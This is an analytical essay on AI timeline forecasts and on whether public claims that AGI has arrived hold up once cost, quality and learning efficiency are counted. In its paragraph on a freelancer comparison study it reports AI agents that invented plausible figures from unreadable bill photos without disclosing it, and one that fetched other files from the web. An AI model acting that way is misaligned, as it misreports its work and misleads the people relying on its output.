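A forecasting model can separate cost from ability because its builders have to enter each assumption. The 2025 timelines model for AI 2027 came close to doing this by including a separate allowance for the superhuman coder's cost and speed. But that allowance covers a different lag, the time it takes for costs to fall from human level to far below it, and it combines cost with speed.

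The price part of that allowance might be short. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, getting from human cost to the looser target of 30 times cheaper takes between a year and a half and a little over two years. But if models already do software tasks at 3% of the human cost, they are about 33 times cheaper and already meet that target, at least on tasks like METR's. Meeting the exact definition would take four to six years at the same rates, because it implied a factor of about 8,000 for the imagined company.

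The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts put much less weight on price. In April 2026 the project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its researchers, had moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it had two new ways to estimate the date, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at those companies. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus one is doubling and extend the trend to the level expected of an Automated Coder. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubled every six months, the uplift would reach 9 after two years.

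Both methods include cost indirectly, because an AI that was too expensive to use would bring in little revenue and speed up few engineers, whatever it could do in a demonstration. A forecast based on these methods is therefore closer to a forecast of affordable AI than the wording of the milestone suggests.

On 10 November the group sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected the fastest progress of the group, had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

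The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Their own model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening so soon, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. Several simpler methods put the new milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their main model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

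The definition of the Superhuman AI Researcher sets no fixed limit on cost, but a company would be unlikely to replace its human researchers with an AI it could afford to run for only a few minutes. As with the Automated Coder, the AI may cost far more than the people it replaces if its research is valuable enough. Forecasters put the chance that TED-AI, which has no cost condition, arrives before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work, but an employer's decision to use it for that work would depend on its price.

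For a forecast this early, even a short lag matters. If TED-AI arrives at the end of 2027 at a hundred times the human cost, and prices fall five- to tenfold a year, it would match human pay between the end of 2029 and late 2030. The wait could be shorter if AI also speeds up the search for cheaper ways to run models. Gundlach and colleagues estimated yearly gains of roughly threefold from algorithms and 1.4-fold from hardware, which together imply a lag of a little over three years. If research on algorithms went 1.7 times as fast, three years of algorithmic gains would take less than two, and the lag would fall to about two years.

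The price of computing could also rise. If AI could do the work of every expert, companies would want far more chips than anyone could quickly make, and the price of using a chip might rise tenfold. If the cost of a given capability otherwise falls fivefold each year, that increase would delay the date when AI meets the cost condition by about 17 months.

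## Which claims that AGI has arrived hold up under each definition

Most forecasters still expected AGI to be years away when several people announced that it had arrived. Few of these people defined the term, and none set a limit on how much the system could cost to run.

### The announcements and the replies

On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote, "I think it is AGI, seriously." In his post, Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), he asked readers to put lots of questions to the model and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks and offered no definition beyond "I know it when I see it." In a follow-up quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he said he didn't mind if others refused to call o3 AGI, but he insisted that it beat people on a vast array of topics. He also admitted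 that fairly simple questions could trick it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, called Tyler Cowen's argument that o3 is AGI "half-assed" (Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*). OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while the average human tester scored 60%. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, treats o3's score as conclusive against Cowen, but adds that a human-level score wouldn't have proved him right. AGI is supposed to cover roughly everything people can do, so failing at one easy thing is stronger evidence than succeeding at one hard thing. For example, a model that can't play hangman is far from AGI, and learning the game wouldn't be enough to change that.

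The most careful argument that AGI is already here is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, which Chen, Belkin and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026. Their starting definition, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They argued that people judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and that we should judge machines the same way. By that standard, current models have already given more evidence of intelligence than we would ask of a person.

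Daniel Story, one of the philosophers who commented on the article, pointed out that the definition measures machines against human abilities, yet Chen and colleagues dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. A disembodied alien might be very intelligent and still be unable to do some of what people do. Kenny Easwaran, another commenter, suggested that intelligent behaviour has to suit the circumstances, which presumably includes being fast enough. A computer that can run any program might run some of them so slowly that it would count as much less intelligent. If so, even a definition based on behaviour needs some limit on resources, though on time rather than money.

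Marcus and two colleagues also replied in *Nature*. In a longer version of the reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects that people who make such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, calling AGI "almost this blurry thing" and saying that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor. The closest he came to defining AGI was describing a system that can learn from its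 users and adapt to their needs, whether it stores its memories in its parameters or in written notes.

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He had made the same claim in March on Lex Fridman's podcast (Fortune, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*), where he defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. His September post didn't mention this test (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

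Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether he had a financial incentive. Huang does, since OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and so does Brockman. Aguilera Briones sensibly points out that a definition isn't false just because its author profits from the verdict, but that this does make it less suitable as a public standard.

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Society therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed earlier, and found that nobody had directly tried Astra on some of them. It also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. A more capable internal model had found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes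 proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

Information Age reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". OpenAI can dismiss the term more easily now that its payments to Microsoft no longer depend on it.

Two other claims are easier to defend because they don't say that AI has reached human level. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig announced that AGI had arrived. They meant that language models could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general but barely articulate.

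The other claim comes from a consultancy, Forrester, whose *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judges Astra by criteria the company had published in August 2025. Publishing the criteria first is good practice, but Forrester's first stage of AGI requires a system only to work effectively within a specific domain "under close supervision", which is less than an employer would expect of most people after their first few months.

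Forrester also accuses critics of raising the threshold. Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard. In his reply to Huang, he instead cited a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, on which success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester has a point, because one of the ten is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. But Astra may also fail much easier tests. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure somebody would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't.

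### Price and quality on paid work

Studies of paid work suggest that cost is not the only thing keeping machines from doing people's work, so the dispute over these claims is probably not mostly about the cost condition.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people and AI agents on the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. Three qualified freelancers worked on each task and could use any software they liked, including AI. The four agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one based on GPT-4o and one on Claude Sonnet 4. A program checked each result at several stages.

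The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average. OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude, or 4% and 10% of the human price. On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88% less time. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

The agents also failed in ways that are expensive to detect. One couldn't read the numbers in photographs of bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. A reviewer who only glanced at the spreadsheet would probably accept it. Another agent had trouble with the company reports it was given and searched the web for different files.

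The formula for the cost per accepted result shows how little the price of computing matters here. Suppose an agent costs $2.39 a run and half of its results are acceptable. It is then cheaper than the freelancer as long as each check costs less than about $10, or 20 minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour. If the computing were free, the limit would rise only to about 25 minutes. Checking invented figures against the original bills could easily take longer than that. And if the agent can't read photographs at all, paying for another attempt won't help. (This leaves out the cost of checking the freelancers' work, which would give the agent somewhat more room.)

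Wang and colleagues measured a similar effect among the freelancers themselves. Those who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it. Those who handed the whole process to AI were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and repair its work. The freelancers who delegated everything may also have been less skilled, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

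These agents are old now. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. All six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on every task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

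Although the average was 82%, an employer who insisted on the full standard would have accepted nothing, so the cost per accepted result would be infinite at any price per token. A less demanding employer might have been satisfied, since two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The test also suggests that checking will stay expensive for a while. The models tended to rely on their first attempts, struggled to identify the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. A company that used such a model to review its own results would spend less on review but let more bad work through.

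Few recent studies compare AI with people on both quality and cost. Of these, TasteVal, a 2026 test of designing machine-learning experiments, is the most favourable to AI. The best model it tested beat human experts at about 3% of their cost, on seven tidy tasks. OpenAI's published results for Astra cover a wider range of work. The AGI Society lists scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of using a computer), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. But these results don't include what it would cost to have people do the same work, so they can't show whether Astra meets a cost condition.

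Supervision can count as a cost or as a failure of ability, depending on the definition. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours. At $25 an hour, his time would have cost $75 even if the model had been free. The model failed under a definition that requires a machine to work unaided, such as the one in the AI Impacts surveys. It succeeded if supervision only counts as a cost, though the total might well exceed the cost of a person doing the job by hand.

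### Learning as efficiently as a person

Chen and colleagues considered the objection that children learn a concept from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. They replied that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays just as well as someone who took one.

This is true of chess, but general intelligence includes the ability to learn something new. If both masters had to learn an unfamiliar game by next week, the faster learner would probably play it better. Chen and colleagues can still maintain that a system with enough existing skills counts as human-level, as it would under most milestone definitions, but they haven't shown that it meets a standard based on learning.

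Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet, or use vast computing power to answer the simplest question. The first complaint is about learning efficiency and the second is about inference cost, and a developer could fix either one without fixing the other.

Larger models learn more from the same data, so it might seem that developers could close the gap with people by building bigger ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, explains why this probably won't work. Under the usual scaling law, a model's average error in predicting text is

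error = *L*<sub>0</sub> + *A* / *N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>*β*</sup>

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model), *D* is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants. More parameters shrink only the middle term. If a developer has divided a fixed computing budget between parameters and data in the best way, the middle term is *β*/*α* times the last one. An infinitely large model would have no middle term, so the last term could grow by a factor of 1 + *β*/*α* before the error was as high as before. The model would then need only (1 + *β*/*α*)<sup>−1/*β*</sup> times as much data.

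With the values that DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022 (0.34 for *α* and 0.28 for *β*), this comes to about 12%. So even making a model infinitely large would cut the data it needs by a factor of only eight or nine. If a model reads ten thousand times as much as a person, that cut would still leave it reading more than a thousand times as much, and closing the remaining gap would require a better way of learning.

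Chollet's theory treats what a system knew before it met a task as prior knowledge rather than experience, and the ARC-AGI-3 games test how fast it learns from then on. Astra did very well by that measure, usually needing fewer moves than the median person. It had trained on far more text than any player had read, but the amount isn't public, and Brockman declined to discuss the model's internal details.

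Forrester notes that what Astra learns in a game also disappears when the run ends. A person who plays for an hour can come back a month later and start from what they remember. Brockman may be right that it makes no difference whether a model keeps its memories in its parameters or in notes, but the notes have to be kept between runs, and the model has to use them well.

Some writers use "efficiency" for both learning and cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research from before Astra, found that AI systems were still 20 to 40 times less efficient than human thinking, even after the price of solving the first set of puzzles had fallen 390-fold. The survey presents these figures together, but neither is much evidence of how close machines were to learning like people.

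### The verdicts

A claim that fails in the first column of this table also fails in the second. For such a claim, the second column is useful for showing whether price is a separate reason it fails.

| Claim | Capability at any cost | Capability at human cost | Human-like learning efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen on o3, April 2025 | **Almost certainly fails.** It scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and simple questions could trick it. | **Fails on quality.** Where its work was good enough, the price usually was too: on GDPval it was 1.47 times cheaper than experts, including checking and retries. | **Fails.** People learn the rules of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from a few examples, and o3 rarely did. |
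| Chen and colleagues on current models, February 2026 | **Probably fails.** A month later the best commercial model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. "Almost all" tasks leaves some room for argument. | **Probably fails on quality.** Computing cost about 3% of human pay on METR's software tasks. *No evidence on cost across all cognitive tasks.* | **Fails if training counts.** Their reply is that learning efficiency doesn't matter. |
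| Huang's test of a $1 billion company, March 2026 | *No evidence.* Nobody has shown an AI building one alone. | *No evidence.* | *No evidence.* The test doesn't measure learning. |
| Brockman and Huang on GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | **Not shown.** It nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, but a later version met Epoch AI's employee standard on no task. | **Fails.** Price is the reason on ARC-AGI-3, at about ten times the human cost per solved game. Quality is the reason on Epoch AI's work. | **Passes on moves in new games.** *No evidence on its training data.* It doesn't retain what it learns in a run. |

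The first column depends on how strictly we read "roughly the full range" of human abilities. Somebody who allows many exceptions could accept the claim about Astra, and perhaps the one by Chen and colleagues. Nobody has run these models on all human tasks with an enormous budget, so it is less certain than the table can show that they fail at any cost. But Epoch AI's tasks are ordinary work for its staff, and there is little reason to think that a slightly larger budget would have let the models do them properly.

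Aguilera Briones reached a compatible result using a different method. He tested a hypothetical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definitions and against evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held up only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on psychological tests or on acquiring skills.

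### When price decides

If all computing were free, Epoch AI would still reject the models' work, and Wang and colleagues' agents would still invent the figures on the bills. Cost is decisive mainly for claims that rest on a very expensive run or many attempts.

The December 2024 preview of o3 is the clearest example. At its high setting, it solved 91.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which Willison estimated cost about $1.15 million. That is nearly $2,900 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. There would have been a fairly good case for calling the preview human-level at these puzzles if the definition ignored cost, but no case if it required the system to cost no more than a person.

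Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are similar, but the gap is much smaller. If computing were free, Astra would be better and cheaper than the median player. The same goes for a claim based on the open Erdős problems, where one solution cost $218 but the whole effort cost at least $44,000 per problem solved.

Allowing many attempts can also hide how unreliable a system is. Suppose a company announces that its model can do 86% of a set of tasks, but it gave the model ten attempts at each task and counted the task as done if any attempt succeeded. If the attempts were independent, each one succeeded about 18% of the time. Under a definition that ignores cost, this may not matter, provided that something can pick out the successful attempt. But an employer would have to pay for all the attempts and for somebody to check them.

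Financial markets offer a different kind of evidence, which also depends on cost. Halperin argues that AGI would raise real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation. By his rule of thumb, each additional percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to real rates, so growth of 10% would push them to near 10%. They have not risen to anything like that level. Roytburg cites a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. Halperin takes this as a hint that investors were disappointed.

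Low interest rates are evidence that AI is not about to transform the economy, but they are only weak evidence against AGI if the definition ignores cost. An extremely expensive AGI would raise interest rates only if investors knew about it and expected it to become cheap and widely used. Cowen said in his original post that markets had already priced in rapid progress in AI, so he didn't expect the prices of securities to move much. He also expected people to take a long time to learn to use AGI properly. His claim that o3 is AGI is therefore refuted by o3's failures at easy puzzles, not by low interest rates.

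### What would make a claim checkable

Anyone who claims that AGI has arrived should first name the system, its version and settings, and the tasks. It also matters who chose the tasks and when. Forrester published its criteria a year before applying them, and Marcus and Brundage published their list before Astra existed, so neither could fit the test to the result. A random sample from a list of occupations would be better still, because a claimant who picks the tasks can leave out whatever the system does badly.

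The claim also needs to specify a human comparison. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI meant by "generally smarter than humans", at what, and with which tools. The comparison matters because, as Epoch AI's results show, the same work can satisfy someone who hires contractors and disappoint someone who expects the standard of an employee.

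Finally, the claimant should give the number of attempts and the spending per accepted result, including failures and the time of anyone who supervised or checked the work. A checkable claim might read like this (the numbers are invented):

The system tried each of 500 randomly chosen office tasks once, without help. Reviewers who didn't know who had done the work accepted 430 of the system's results and 440 from professionals with five years' experience. With failures and review included, each accepted result cost $64 from the system and $273 from the professionals.

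The system was about as good as the professionals, since chance could easily produce a difference of ten tasks. It was also about four times cheaper, which matters if the definition includes cost. Under either definition, the claim covers only office tasks. A definition based on learning efficiency would require one more figure, such as how much instruction or practice each side needed on a task that was new to both.

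Huang's test of a billion-dollar company shows how much the missing details can matter. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this remains hypothetical until one person with a model, or an agent alone, has done it. Even then, one success might not mean much. If AI agents started 10,000 companies with $200,000 each and only one became worth $1 billion, the agents' owners would have spent $2 billion to get it.
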